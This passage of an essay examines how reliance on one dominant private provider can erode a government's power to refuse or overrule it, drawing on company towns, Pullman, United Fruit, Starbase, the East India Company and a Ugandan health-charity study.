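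Bargaining together with other customers, Emerson's fourth remedy, helps only if the provider needs their business or they can switch to another provider. Britain's emergency services bargained jointly over Airwave, their radio network, but still needed the regulator to cap its prices because they had no other network to use. A cap works as long as the provider can't influence the regulator.

### Writing the rules

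So far, the provider has used its power to get better terms from a customer. The political economist Susan Strange thought that another kind of power, which she called structural power, mattered more. She described it as "the power to decide how things shall be done" in a passage quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Strange identified four sources: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. Someone with structural power can change which options other people have without telling them which one to pick.

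In the 1950s and 1960s, oil-producing countries were free to turn the big oil companies away, but most couldn't afford to because the royalties were so much larger than any other income. They became able to challenge the companies after they had learned the oil business themselves and saved some of the royalties they had depended on.

Larkford's provider might acquire structural power without seeking it. When the state sets a technical standard for dispatch software, it needs advice from engineers who understand such systems, and most of them now work for the provider. Even if their advice is honest, the standard may closely resemble the provider's product. Every rival then has to meet that standard, even in cities that have never hired the provider. A few experienced engineers on the public payroll would at least give the state a second opinion.

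Zingales argues that market power and political power reinforce each other. A dominant firm is better able to influence politicians, partly because it can credibly promise them jobs later. At the peak of the financial crisis, for example, a job offer from JP Morgan was worth more than one from Citigroup, because Citigroup might not survive. A dominant firm also has more reason to seek influence, since it has more profits that a hostile government could take. If it succeeds, it can use the rules to keep competitors out, which gives it still more market power. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

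Large companies can spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, when its revenue was $80 billion. Zingales thinks that powerful firms don't need to spend much, and that their influence is better judged by what they get. He points out that Congress kept extending copyright when Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to run out, even though longer copyright can't encourage dead authors to write. He also cites a finding that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied.

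Judging power by results is reasonable but easy to abuse. If heavy lobbying is treated as evidence that a firm is powerful, and light lobbying as evidence that it is too powerful to need any, then no amount of lobbying could count against the theory. Firms also sometimes get what they want because it is good policy, and banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that matter to regulators. The copyright example is more convincing because it is hard to think of a public-interest reason for the extension.

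The circle can be broken even at this late stage. The United States banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened its antitrust law in 1914, and in the 1930s separated commercial from investment banking and broke up pyramids of utility companies. Zingales says that restoring the balance took four decades of painful reform. He credits several things with holding the circle back: news media independent of both companies and the government, limits on private campaign money, independent courts and prosecutors, and a public suspicious of business influence. Larkford's council can't create most of these alone, which is another reason for it to act at an earlier step.

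Zingales doesn't want companies to be powerless, because he warns that a state that is too strong will be tempted to take their property or most of what they earn. The American Institute for Economic Research complains that he overlooks the possibility of a government controlling companies that stay private on paper. This is a little unfair, since he does worry about expropriation, but the possibility matters a great deal for a city like Larkford. If one provider holds the city's records, advises its residents and sends its ambulances, a mayor who gained control of that provider would control all three services, perhaps without a council vote.

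## What do company towns show?

Larkford's provider ran three of the city's services. In a company town, one firm ran nearly all local services and was also the employer and the landlord. Economists have argued for decades about whether this left residents worse off.

### Five days' notice

Coal often lay where few people lived, so mining companies had to build housing and stores for their workers. In an encyclopedia entry on company towns, the economist Lawrence Boyd explains that the company also hired the police, collected the garbage, dispensed justice, and handled or ignored complaints. Because it owned the land, it could keep competing stores out. In the early 1920s, the United States Coal Commission found that 65 to 80% of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20% in most of the Midwest.

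A miner could rent his house as long as he worked for the company and stayed on good terms with it. Leases usually let the company end the tenancy with five days' notice. Many banned anyone who didn't work for the company from living on the property or even walking onto it, and some gave the company a right to enter. Exit and voice were hard to separate because a miner who complained too loudly might have to leave.

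In quiet years, these clauses probably made little difference to most families. During strikes, companies used them to evict strikers, and some also turned away peddlers and deliveries from independent stores. In May 1920, private detectives evicted the families of union miners from company houses near Matewan, West Virginia, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed. The next year, thousands of armed miners fought sheriff's deputies and company guards at Blair Mountain until federal troops arrived.

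### Did the company store cheat anyone?

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found little support for the popular claim that coal companies took back miners' wages through high store prices and kept them in debt so they couldn't leave. He found that company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby, and that companies charged normal rents. Most miners owed the store nothing, and companies seldom carried a miner's debt for more than two weeks. Scrip, the companies' private money, was an advance on wages, and miners received the rest in cash on payday.

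The Coal Commission's 1922 survey found only a small difference in food prices. Company stores charged 4.2% more than independent stores in southern West Virginia and 7% more in Alabama. Fishback and Lauszus (1989) found in *The Quality of Services in Company Towns* that company towns and independent towns in the coal region had similar sanitation, though both lagged behind major cities. Workers demanded higher wages to make up for worse sanitation or higher rents.

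*In Defense of the Company Town*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains why a company might not want to overcharge at its store. Suppose an independent shopkeeper has the only store in an isolated mining town and charges each family $5 a month too much. The mine then has to offer about $5 more in wages to attract workers. If the mine owns the store, it gains nothing by overcharging, because it has to pay the extra $5 back in wages. Miners also benefited from renting, because anyone who bought a house in a one-mine town would be stuck with it if the mine closed.

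This defence works only if miners can go elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The economics of the coal company town* (Boyd, 1993) used the Coal Commission's data to compare whole mining districts. Food was up to 15% cheaper in districts with few company towns, and real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70% higher than in districts where company towns predominated.

Most of that gap came from pay. With food 15% cheaper, incomes in dollars would have to be about 45% higher to produce a 70% gap. The 70% figure is probably too high, because Boyd had prices only for food, which made up 30 to 45% of miners' budgets. If everything else cost the same in both places, the gap would still be a little over 50%.

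Fishback and Boyd can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Suppose every mine in one West Virginia valley offers a miner a living worth $80 a month, and every mine in Illinois offers $120. If one valley mine's store charges more for flour, that mine has to pay higher wages than its neighbours, so anyone who compares mines within the valley will conclude that company stores do no harm. The $40 gap appears only in a comparison with Illinois, and it can last as long as miners can't easily move there. Boyd concludes that miners moved freely within districts but not between them.

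His results for different kinds of workers fit this explanation. In West Virginia counties with fewer employers, "trackmen", who were apparently boys and young men, earned lower daily wages, but adult miners didn't. A boy who lived with his parents presumably couldn't threaten to take a job in the next county.

This evidence doesn't prove that company towns made miners poor, because companies built the towns in isolated places, where miners would have had few alternatives anyway, and Illinois miners had a strong union. Whatever the cause, miners in southern West Virginia were less able than those in Illinois to refuse what they were offered. The towns declined once cars and highways let miners live farther from the mine.

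### The model town

George Pullman, whose company made railway sleeping cars, opened the best-known American company town just south of Chicago in 1881. It had solid brick houses with gas and running water, as well as parks, a library and a theatre. The company owned all of it, including the church. In 1885 the economist Richard Ely admired the housing but called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". Residents were wary of criticising the company, which could end a lease at ten days' notice.

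After the financial panic of 1893, orders for new cars collapsed. Over the following months the company cut wages by about a quarter on average but didn't lower rents, so some families had very little left for food. It kept paying shareholders the usual dividend. The company argued that it was taking contracts at a loss to keep the works open, and that its houses already earned less than it had planned.

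In May 1894, a committee of workers asked the company to restore wages or lower rents. The company refused and laid off three committee members the next day, though it denied any connection. The workers went on strike. In June, members of the American Railway Union began refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars, which stopped much of the rail traffic west of Chicago. The federal government obtained a court order against the union and sent in troops, and the strike collapsed in July.

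A federal commission later found that rents in Pullman were 20 to 25% higher than for similar housing nearby, not counting the town's beauty and sanitation. It also criticised the company for refusing arbitration. In 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the company's charter to make railway cars didn't allow it to own a town, and ordered the company to sell the property it didn't need for its business.

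An inspector who looked at Pullman's drains, schools and death rates in 1892 would have rated the town excellent, but he would have learned more about the company's power by reading a lease. Workers were free to live elsewhere, and many did, but they suspected that the company laid off its tenants last when work was scarce. A strike is a late warning, since by then people have already lost their wages and sometimes their homes. An inspector could have had an earlier warning by finding out what happened to the first few people who complained.

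### An outsider on the sidewalk

Residents who could lose their jobs and houses may not complain, so it can take an outsider to test a company's power. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation, which paid a deputy sheriff to police it. The town had ordinary streets and shops, and anyone could walk in. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when the company's representatives told her she needed a permit and wouldn't get one. She refused to leave, and Alabama convicted her of trespassing.

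In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three. It held that a company that opens its town to the public can't use its property rights to take away freedom of speech and religion there. Gulf Shipbuilding kept its houses and streets and lost only the power to decide who could speak on the streets. This remedy is milder than the one in Pullman, and a government can use it without running the town itself.

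In the 1970s, the Court refused to apply the ruling to shopping centres and limited it to private property with all the features of a town. A company that controls a few of the things people depend on, but not the whole town, can therefore fall outside it.

### Bananas and hospitals

The strongest evidence that a company town can make people better off comes from Costa Rica, where the United Fruit Company grew bananas from 1899 to 1984. Its land covered almost a tenth of the country. The company was the only employer on that land, required its workers to live on the plantations, and provided their houses, schools, hospitals and shops.

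Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, measured the company's effect by comparing families on either side of one stretch of the plantation's border, where the land on both sides had the same elevation, slope and temperature. Comparing families across a plantation's border would usually be misleading, because the company chose the best banana land. But the government redrew this stretch in 1904 to settle a dispute with the company. The new line roughly followed a river, keeping to the edges of existing plots so as not to break them up. Hardly anyone had lived there before the company came. The border then stayed where it was, because the law forbade selling the land outside it back to the company.

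The study used four censuses from 1973 to 2011 and counted a household as poor if it lacked adequate housing, sanitation, education or means of support. Among households within five kilometres of the border, those on the company's side were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, and the average poverty rate was 48%. In 1973, the company's side had 29% less poverty, and a little under half of that gap remained in 2011, 27 years after the company left. Migrants to the plantations had less schooling than migrants elsewhere, so the lower poverty wasn't due to the company attracting better-educated people.

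The published version has somewhat different numbers. Méndez and Van Patten's 2022 *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* gives a gap of 10.3 points along a longer part of the border, and estimates that incomes were 9.6% higher on the company's side. It also puts the company's share of Costa Rica's workforce at between 3.5% and 5%, rather than about 7%. Either figure understates how much the country depended on the company, which accounted for 58% of Costa Rica's exports in 1950.

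The company's spending on services is the most likely explanation for the gap. Between 1947 and 1963, it spent an average of 23% more per pupil than the government. Its hospitals were among the best in the country, though they mostly served its own workers and their families.

The company spent this money because workers kept leaving, often to pick coffee, which paid well at harvest time. In the early 1920s, one manager estimated that labourers in his division stayed less than two months on average. A 1925 company report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, and concluded that the company had to "take an interest in our people" if it wanted to keep them.

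To estimate the effect on the whole country, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model in which workers choose where to live and the company chooses how much to spend on wages and on services. The company can pay less when workers find it harder to leave. In the model, it keeps wages low, spends heavily on services, and raises Costa Rica's overall welfare by 2.9%. If workers were half as mobile, the same company would lower welfare by 6%. The abstract of the final paper, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), gives no welfare figure but still reports the central finding that the company invested more when workers were more mobile.

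The 2.9% and the 6% depend on the model's assumptions, but there is some direct evidence that mobility mattered. Black Costa Ricans lived mainly near the Caribbean coast and for a time couldn't move to the Pacific side. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, households in the company's former area had about 0.21 fewer unmet basic needs than those outside it, but for households with a Black member the difference was only about 0.04. Those censuses came long after the company had left, so other kinds of discrimination may partly explain the smaller difference.

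High turnover in the 1920s was a sign that workers had some power over the company. By the end of the decade, the company had built more schools and better housing, and managers reported fewer labour shortages. That might mean workers were happier, or that they now had more to lose by leaving, since a family that left the plantation also lost its house, school and doctor. A government would have to find out whether workers who wanted to leave still could.

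### The same company in Honduras and Guatemala

Comparing families across a border also can't measure the company's effects on the whole country. If the company kept national taxes low or kept a dictator in office, families on both sides lived with the result, so it wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

United Fruit financed the 1932 presidential campaign of Tiburcio Carías in Honduras, according to *Political Institutional Change, Obsolescing Legitimacy, and Multinational Corporations* (Bucheli and Kim, 2012). Carías became a dictator and ruled until 1949. He gave the company tax exemptions and supported it against strikers. Between 1931 and 1949, the company lent his government and its predecessor about $2.4 million, mostly for weapons and soldiers' pay. During the 1930s, it also owned the country's main newspaper and radio broadcaster, and one of its lawyers was president of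 the Congress.

In Guatemala, United Fruit worked closely with two dictators. Under the second, Jorge Ubico, it received land in return for a promise to build a port, then dropped the project and kept the land. Ubico allowed nobody to protest. Jacobo Arbenz, elected after Ubico's fall, began to redistribute land in 1953, including some of United Fruit's, and the company fiercely opposed him. In 1954, rebel soldiers with American support forced him out, and the new military government stopped his reforms. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying influenced the US government, which also feared communism.

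Costa Rica had a working congress, competitive elections and coffee growers who needed workers to be free to move. The company had influence there too. After a critic of the company became president in 1910, it threatened to leave if he raised its taxes, and lent the government money to pay its foreign debt. But the government raised the company's taxes in 1926 and sided with striking banana workers in 1934. In 1959, Congress required employers to pay a year-end bonus, and the company agreed to pay it after a strike.

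The company was in the same business in all three countries, so much of the difference in its conduct probably came from who could refuse it. The countries also differed in other ways, and Honduras was poorer and more dependent on bananas. Still, a government that judged United Fruit only by its hospitals would have missed most of what the company did in Honduras.

In Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's model of Costa Rica, the company helps the country partly because the state collects only 13% of national income in tax and can't afford equally good schools and hospitals. If the state had collected 19%, the company would have lowered welfare by 1.9%. But the company had resisted the taxes that might have made the state stronger.

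### Starbase

The United States has a new company town at the southern tip of Texas, next to the launch site of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. In May 2025, residents voted 212 to 6 to make it a city called Starbase, according to The Week's *Elon Musk's SpaceX has created a new city in Texas*. The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025) suggested that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, may be the first entrepreneur in modern times to incorporate a town almost solely for his own employees.

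The city is now building a government. *SpaceX's Starbase city is getting its own court* (O'Kane, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Starbase had a volunteer fire department and was working on a police department. Its administrator had also proposed a municipal court, with the mayor as judge until the city appointed one. *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* (Koithan, 2026) reported that in September the city, which then had about 500 residents, was looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor. One commissioner is a senior SpaceX director, but another works for a pharmaceutical company, according to the City of Starbase's *City Commission* page.

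In some ways, Starbase's residents are much better protected than miners were. Starbase is a public city, so the Constitution binds it directly and residents don't need to rely on *Marsh*. They can vote by secret ballot, and rocket engineers can probably find other jobs more easily than a West Virginia miner could. SpaceX has good reason to treat them well, because many would leave if it didn't.

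People who live outside the city have less protection, because they can't vote in Starbase and the company doesn't need to recruit them. The city wants to expand, and landowners and activists worry about the environmental effects (Leaños, 2026, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*). In September 2026, a federal court refused to block a land exchange that gives SpaceX more than 700 acres of a wildlife refuge for 683 acres of private land (Rowe, 2026, *Federal court allows SpaceX and Federal Government to proceed with Texas land*).

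Outsiders, whom a survey of living standards in Starbase wouldn't cover, also object when the authorities close the nearby beach for launches. In June, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution preserves public access to beaches but doesn't let private groups sue to enforce it (Langford and Lindell, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to block beach closures for SpaceX launches*). The public therefore relies mainly on officials to keep the beach open. By November, Texas was considering a land deal with SpaceX, and some people feared that the state would hand over control of the beach. The city said the beach wasn't part of the deal (Garcia, 2026, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*).

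## What do chartered companies show?

United Fruit pressured governments, but some European trading companies became governments themselves, with written permission from their rulers. Historians call them company-states (Stern, *The Company-State*, 2011). A company-state belonged to profit-seeking private investors, but it could also wage war, make treaties with non-European rulers, run courts, issue coins and collect taxes.

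The most powerful chartered company was the English East India Company. Its first charter, in 1600, gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia and let it make laws for its own people there. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces how it acquired its other powers. It gained the right to raise its own forces in 1661, control of Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint coins in 1677. By the middle of the nineteenth century it ruled most of India.

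### Why rulers gave these powers away

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that rulers delegated power to companies because the rulers were weak. Seventeenth-century kings struggled to govern their own countries and often paid private contractors to collect their taxes. The kings couldn't afford fleets and forts on the other side of the world. Merchants could raise the money, but they wanted a monopoly in return for the risk. They also needed to act without asking the king first, since a letter to India and its reply took about ten months.

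The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal also set up companies but kept control of them, and these mostly failed. A ruler who wanted a successful company had to accept that he couldn't easily command it. French kings, for example, promised investors secure capital and a say in management, then broke every promise. The shares were so unattractive that nobles could settle fines by buying some.

In 1682 the Company sued Thomas Sandys, who had tried to trade with Asia without its permission. It argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible. Sandys's lawyers replied that such powers made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The English court sided with the Company but held that its powers came from the king. The court also remarked that the Company had possessed the trade for nearly a hundred years, and that possession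 would in time give it a right.

### What the Company offered in India

*Origins of Colonialism* (Roy, 2025) explains why many Indians wanted to deal with the Company. Inland states depended on land taxes, which collapsed when the monsoon failed. Coastal towns were safer because they could bring in food by sea. The Company invited traders and craftsmen to settle in its towns, set up markets and used market taxes to help pay for police.

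In the 1740s, the Marathas, a power based in western India, raided Bengal, and many wealthy families fled to Calcutta, which the Company defended. Merchants in the south-west who feared the state of Mysore moved to the Company's town of Tellicherry, which they considered an "oasis of peace and security and good government". Later the biggest towns also offered better courts, credit and insurance. Each family had good reason to move, but as bankers and traders left for the coast, inland towns lost their credit and tax base, and their rulers became weaker.

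The Company offered those rulers soldiers. After the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, began to break up in the early eighteenth century, the states that succeeded it fought one another for revenue. Many gave the Company land in return for its help. The Company's soldiers could win a ruler his current war, but giving up land left him with less money for his own army, so he was more likely to need help with the next one.

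Bengal was the Company's richest acquisition. In 1756 its ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey the next year, with help from traitors at the nawab's court. The Company backed a new nawab, forced him out in 1760, and then fell out with his successor. In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's revenue, which let it tax at least 10 million people, about twice the population of England.

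Roy stresses that the Company nearly always had Indian allies, whereas Srivastava describes Bengal as a conquest. Both descriptions are partly right, since merchants chose to move to Calcutta, but a nawab who owed his throne to the Company's army could hardly refuse its terms. Larkford's council was much freer to refuse when it signed its first contract.

### Who gained

The Company's shareholders and senior employees profited greatly from Bengal, and so did some Indian merchants and bankers. From 1767 the Company paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year to keep Bengal's revenue. The farmers who paid the taxes had no say in this, and the Company didn't improve most Indians' lives. Its history is therefore evidence about a service that rulers, merchants and a treasury welcomed, but not about one that served a whole population well.

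In 1769 and 1770 the rains failed and Bengal starved. Floods and disease followed. The Company and the nawab shared the administration, but neither trusted the other with information about the crisis. Indian rulers usually cut landlords' taxes in a famine, hoping the landlords would feed people. The Company refused because it suspected the landlords were loyal to the nawab. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, a number historians still dispute. He also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, so a shareholder who looked only at revenue would have seen nothing wrong.

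Critics in London, including Adam Smith and the politician Edmund Burke, blamed the Company's inaction. Roy thinks the disaster was too big for tax relief to solve, because the whole revenue would have fed people for only a few days. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify taking the usual taxes from people who were starving.

Reports of the famine shocked people in Britain, but Parliament legislated only after the Company ran short of money. By 1772, the Company couldn't pay the Treasury its £400,000. It had spent heavily on wars, its employees were corrupt, and Dutch smugglers had taken much of its tea trade in America. A banking crisis that year made the Bank of England reluctant to lend it more, so the Company asked the government to rescue it.

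### Control by instalments

The government offered the Company £1.5 million if it accepted more supervision. The House of Commons resolved that the Company's military and civil powers in India belonged by right to the state, and the directors answered that they would rather go without the money. The prime minister, Lord North, then dropped the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the monopoly in place because it was the main way of getting Indian revenue to Britain. The Regulating Act of 1773 created the post of governor-general, which went to Hastings. The rescue also included the Tea Act, which made the Company's tea cheaper in America and provoked the Boston Tea Party, according to a Talking Points Memo essay on the Company's power.

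A much stronger bill in 1783 would have replaced the Company's government of India with a council chosen by ministers and their allies. It failed in the House of Lords, and the ministry fell. The India Act of 1784 instead put six commissioners in London alongside the directors, gave the British government the final say, and banned the Company from pursuing schemes of conquest.

Supervisors in London depended on what people in India told them. In the 1780s, the directors wanted to cut unnecessary posts, but they admitted they often couldn't find out what a post was worth, so they let their officials in India decide. The ban on conquest didn't work either. The commissioners didn't stop the Company from fighting Mysore twice more before 1800 and taking much of its territory.

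Burke, who had once defended the Company, persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings. The trial began in 1788, and the Lords acquitted him seven years later. But the trial established that Parliament could hold the Company's officials to account for what they did in India.

From 1793 the Company's charter ran for twenty years at a time, and Parliament took something away at each renewal. In 1813 it opened trade with India to other British merchants. In 1833 it ended the Company's trading but let it go on governing. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay spoke in favour of the bill that kept the Company in charge, even though he told the Commons that a company of traders seemed "as little fitted for imperial functions as the Merchant Tailors' Company", according to an extract in Stern's book. In 1853 Parliament took away the directors' power to hand out civil service posts.

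In 1857, much of northern India rebelled. Roy points out that merchants and the port cities stayed loyal to the Company. The revolt was strongest inland, where the old rulers had lost most. The British government took over the following year, though Indians couldn't vote it out either. The government kept most of the Company's army and officials, so it didn't have to build an administration from nothing. A state may therefore be able to replace a provider's owners long before it could replace the provider's staff.

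### What people in London could have seen

The East India Company was useful to the Crown long before it held Bengal. *Merchants and States* (Mentz, 2018) describes how Charles II got £50,000 from it in 1666 and £70,000 the next year by promising to support its monopoly. In 1709 it lent the government £3 million for a war with France. Mentz draws on a theory that European rulers sold rights to merchants because they needed money, while the Mughal emperors collected so much land tax that they had no need to. On this theory, a government short of money is more likely to give away control than a rich one.

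The loans soon became an argument against regulation. When critics asked for more state oversight in 1677, the Company's defenders called it a pillar of state finance and said that changing its charter would be a grave mistake. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) also describes a 1693 parliamentary inquiry that found the Company had been bribing members of Parliament and ministers.

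Most of the Company's influence didn't require bribes. In 1733, for example, Lord Egmont called on a director to ask for a job in Madras for his cousin. Middle-class savers bought the Company's bonds because they seemed safe, and ministers didn't want to frighten those savers. Nearly a quarter of MPs held its shares according to Marcuzzi and Terzi, or about 40% according to the historian William Dalrymple, in a *New York Times* article that Common Dreams reported in September 2026. The figures may refer to different years, but both mean that many of the people who voted on the Company's future would have lost money if the Crown had taken it over.

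After 1765, little about the Company's power remained hidden. In 1769, Clive told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over 20 million people and had an army of 50,000. In 1772 William Bolts, a merchant the Company had expelled from Bengal, wrote that it was "excessively ridiculous" to give unlimited sovereign authority to mere traders. Bolts had a grudge, but he was right about who governed Bengal. By 1781 Thomas Pownall, a former colonial governor, was warning that the Company's collapse would mean "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire".

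Srivastava looked for a subtler sign in the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders. She found that the Company gradually came to treat its powers as its own rather than as a privilege lent by the Crown. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. In 1783 they wrote of "rights and privileges" again, so an official who watched only the wording of petitions could easily have been misled. The directors' claim in 1767 that the government had no right to a share of Bengal's revenue was a clearer sign.

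None of these signs would have been enough on its own. The Bank of England, which opened in 1694, also lent the government large sums and had MPs among its shareholders, but it never governed a province. A warning based on loans alone would have applied to both the Bank and the Company. The Company also had an army, courts and a monopoly, in places that the government couldn't inspect.

Even all the signs together would not have been enough to predict the Company's rule in Bengal. Roy thinks that accidents and the ambitions of a few men in India did much to bring about the Company's rule there, and that the directors in London didn't know everything that was happening and couldn't control it. In 1709, a careful observer could have said that Parliament would find the Company hard to overrule, but nobody could have known what the Company would do with that freedom.

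### Why governments held back

Governments feared that restraining their own companies would help their rivals. England chartered its company partly to stop the Dutch from monopolising the spice trade, and the Dutch merged their traders into one company in 1602 to fight Portugal and compete with England. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that after this, neither state could weaken its company without strengthening the other's. This reasoning made sense for each country, but it left every company with less supervision than its own government might have wanted.

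The companies could also drag their governments into quarrels. In 1623, Dutch company officials on the island of Ambon executed ten English company men for an alleged plot. England and the Dutch Republic were both Protestant and had common enemies in Europe, yet the Dutch company resisted a settlement for decades.

Rivalry with France can't fully explain the delay, because Britain had largely defeated France in India by 1763 and Parliament still took another ten years to pass the Regulating Act. By then the money mattered at least as much. If the Company failed, the Treasury would lose the payments from it and the customs duties on tea, and thousands of savers would lose money too.

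Some people had a better reason to hesitate. Whoever governed India could hand out many well-paid jobs, and in the eighteenth century ministers used jobs to buy votes in Parliament. Opponents of the 1783 bill said it would give this patronage to the politicians who had written it. George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as his enemy. He had selfish reasons for this, but a government that took India from the Company really might have become harder for Parliament to control.

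### The Dutch company and the Hudson's Bay Company

The Dutch East India Company was more violent in its early years than the English one, and it killed or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the supply of nutmeg. It also did less to attract local merchants. Roy says it controlled trade in Southeast Asia so tightly that little capital came in except its own. By the late eighteenth century it ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

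For most of that century, governing its territories cost the Company more than it earned from trade, according to Phillips and Sharman. Reformers tried to change the Company, but the families who ran it were closely related to those who ran the republic. The state nationalised the Company in 1795, when it was effectively bankrupt, and later turned its territories into a colonial empire. The Dutch public had to take over a failing business, which is a different danger from a successful one that dictates terms. An inspector who treated high profits as a sign of power would have missed this danger.

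The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, comes closer to benign scale, at least from London's point of view. On paper it had the same sort of powers over a huge part of North America, including its own courts and the right to make war on indigenous peoples, but in practice it bought furs and depended almost entirely on indigenous hunters to supply them. Until the Company merged with its main rival in 1821, many of the hunters could sell to other traders instead. A review of Phillips and Sharman's book for the Independent Institute even says that the trade richly benefited both sides.

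Britain could have done without the beaver fur that the Hudson's Bay Company supplied for hats, and its government didn't rely on the Company for loans. When settlers began to threaten its hold on the land, the Company gave up its territory for £300,000, and Canada took over in 1870. Nobody consulted the people who lived there, and the Métis of the Red River, who were of mixed indigenous and European descent, set up their own government in protest. The charters of the two English companies looked alike, so an official couldn't have learned from them which company Britain would find hard to overrule.

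### Does reform come only after a crisis?

Marcuzzi and Terzi studied these companies to draw lessons for SpaceX, which now launches most of the mass that reaches orbit. They conclude that states tended to intervene only when the consequences of doing nothing had become politically hard to ignore, and that by then the companies' arrangements were deeply entrenched. The Regulating Act followed a financial crisis, the takeover of 1858 followed a rebellion, and the Dutch nationalised a company that was already failing.

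The reforms of 1813 and 1833 fit less well with the idea that reform takes a crisis. Marcuzzi and Terzi are right that the 1813 reform came only after decades of entrenchment had made it difficult, but no collapse forced Parliament to act. The Company's charter was about to expire, and merchants in other British ports wanted a share of the trade. Because the expiry date was known in advance, the Company's opponents could prepare for it. Britain also reduced the Hudson's Bay Company's powers without a crisis at home.

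Parliament moved much faster against the Royal African Company, which had received its charter in 1672. Independent traders campaigned against its monopoly, and Parliament opened the trade to them in 1698. The revolution of 1688 had helped them by weakening monopolies that rested on a royal charter. But the trade was in slaves, and the independent traders shipped far more people than the Company, which had shipped around 188,000. Breaking up a monopoly disperses power, but it doesn't protect people whom both the monopolist and its competitors are free to harm.

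Companies that governments restrained early also tend to have less dramatic histories, so a study of the most famous cases will probably make early reform look rarer than it was. The claim that reform comes "only after crisis" is best read as a warning about providers that a treasury, a legislature and a country's savers all rely on.

Many historians are uneasy about using these companies as models for modern firms. Stern writes in *The English East India Company and the Modern Corporation* (2016) that people have used the Company's story for so many purposes that the comparisons are badly strained. Clegg (2016) defends a closer connection, arguing that the Company pioneered much of how multinational firms organise themselves. But a similar management structure is weak evidence of whether a government could overrule a firm. Dalrymple compares the Company with today's technology giants but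 points out that none of them has its own army. The Company's army had 200,000 soldiers at its peak, twice as many as Britain's.

Larkford also differs from the British state in that it began with its own dispatchers and lost them. In 1600 the British state couldn't have governed Bombay, let alone Bengal, and people at the time thought it normal for rulers to share sovereignty with towns, guilds and companies. The state grew stronger while the Company did, and by 1858 it could take over. Larkford is more like the Indian rulers who had their own armies and revenues, paid the Company for protection, and ended up unable to refuse it.

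## Does private provision of public goods weaken the state?

The East India Company's client states in India gave up land in exchange for protection, and each transfer left them weaker. Most private providers take no territory and some charge nothing, so it isn't obvious that their help would weaken a government.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the supplier can't easily keep people from using it. A storm warning is an example. In everyday use the term also covers schools, clinics and policing, which benefit the whole community even though their providers could turn people away.

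People who argue about private provision often confuse several effects. The service may get better or worse, the government may become less able to run it, and citizens may come to trust the government less or ask less of it. One can happen without the others. A charity could treat more patients than the health ministry and hire away the ministry's nurses, while the patients gave the president the credit.

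### A health charity in Uganda

Around 2009, Uganda's government tried to place volunteer health workers in rural villages across the country. The volunteers visited pregnant women and families with small children, gave out basic medicines and advised people when to go to a clinic. The government wanted two in every village, but in the twelve areas that researchers later studied, it found one in only about half of the villages. A year later, one of the world's largest charities started sending its own health workers into these areas. They did much the same job, but they also sold products such as soap and fortified oil, and earned about $19 a month in commission.

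In *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025) could measure the charity's effect because the villages it entered first were chosen at random. According to their working paper, *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (2020), the charity entered 66 of 127 villages, and 36 of those 66 already had a government health worker. The researchers compared households in all 127 villages two and a half years later.

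In villages without a government worker, the charity raised the share of households that got care from any health worker by 31 percentage points. Among households with a birth, the share in which a baby died fell from about 13% to 6%.

In villages that already had a government worker, the charity hired that worker about half the time. Across all these villages, the share of households that got care from anyone fell by 14 percentage points, from 59%. Infant deaths rose where the charity hired the government's worker and fell where it hired someone else. This last comparison is weaker than the others because the charity's hiring wasn't random, and it was more likely to hire the government's worker in small villages.

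Care got worse even though the same person was doing the job for better pay. Deserranno and colleagues think the commissions explain much of this. In a separate survey, the charity's workers reported spending only 21 to 37% of their time on free health care, or three to five hours for someone working thirteen hours a week. Government volunteers in similar places spent about ten hours.

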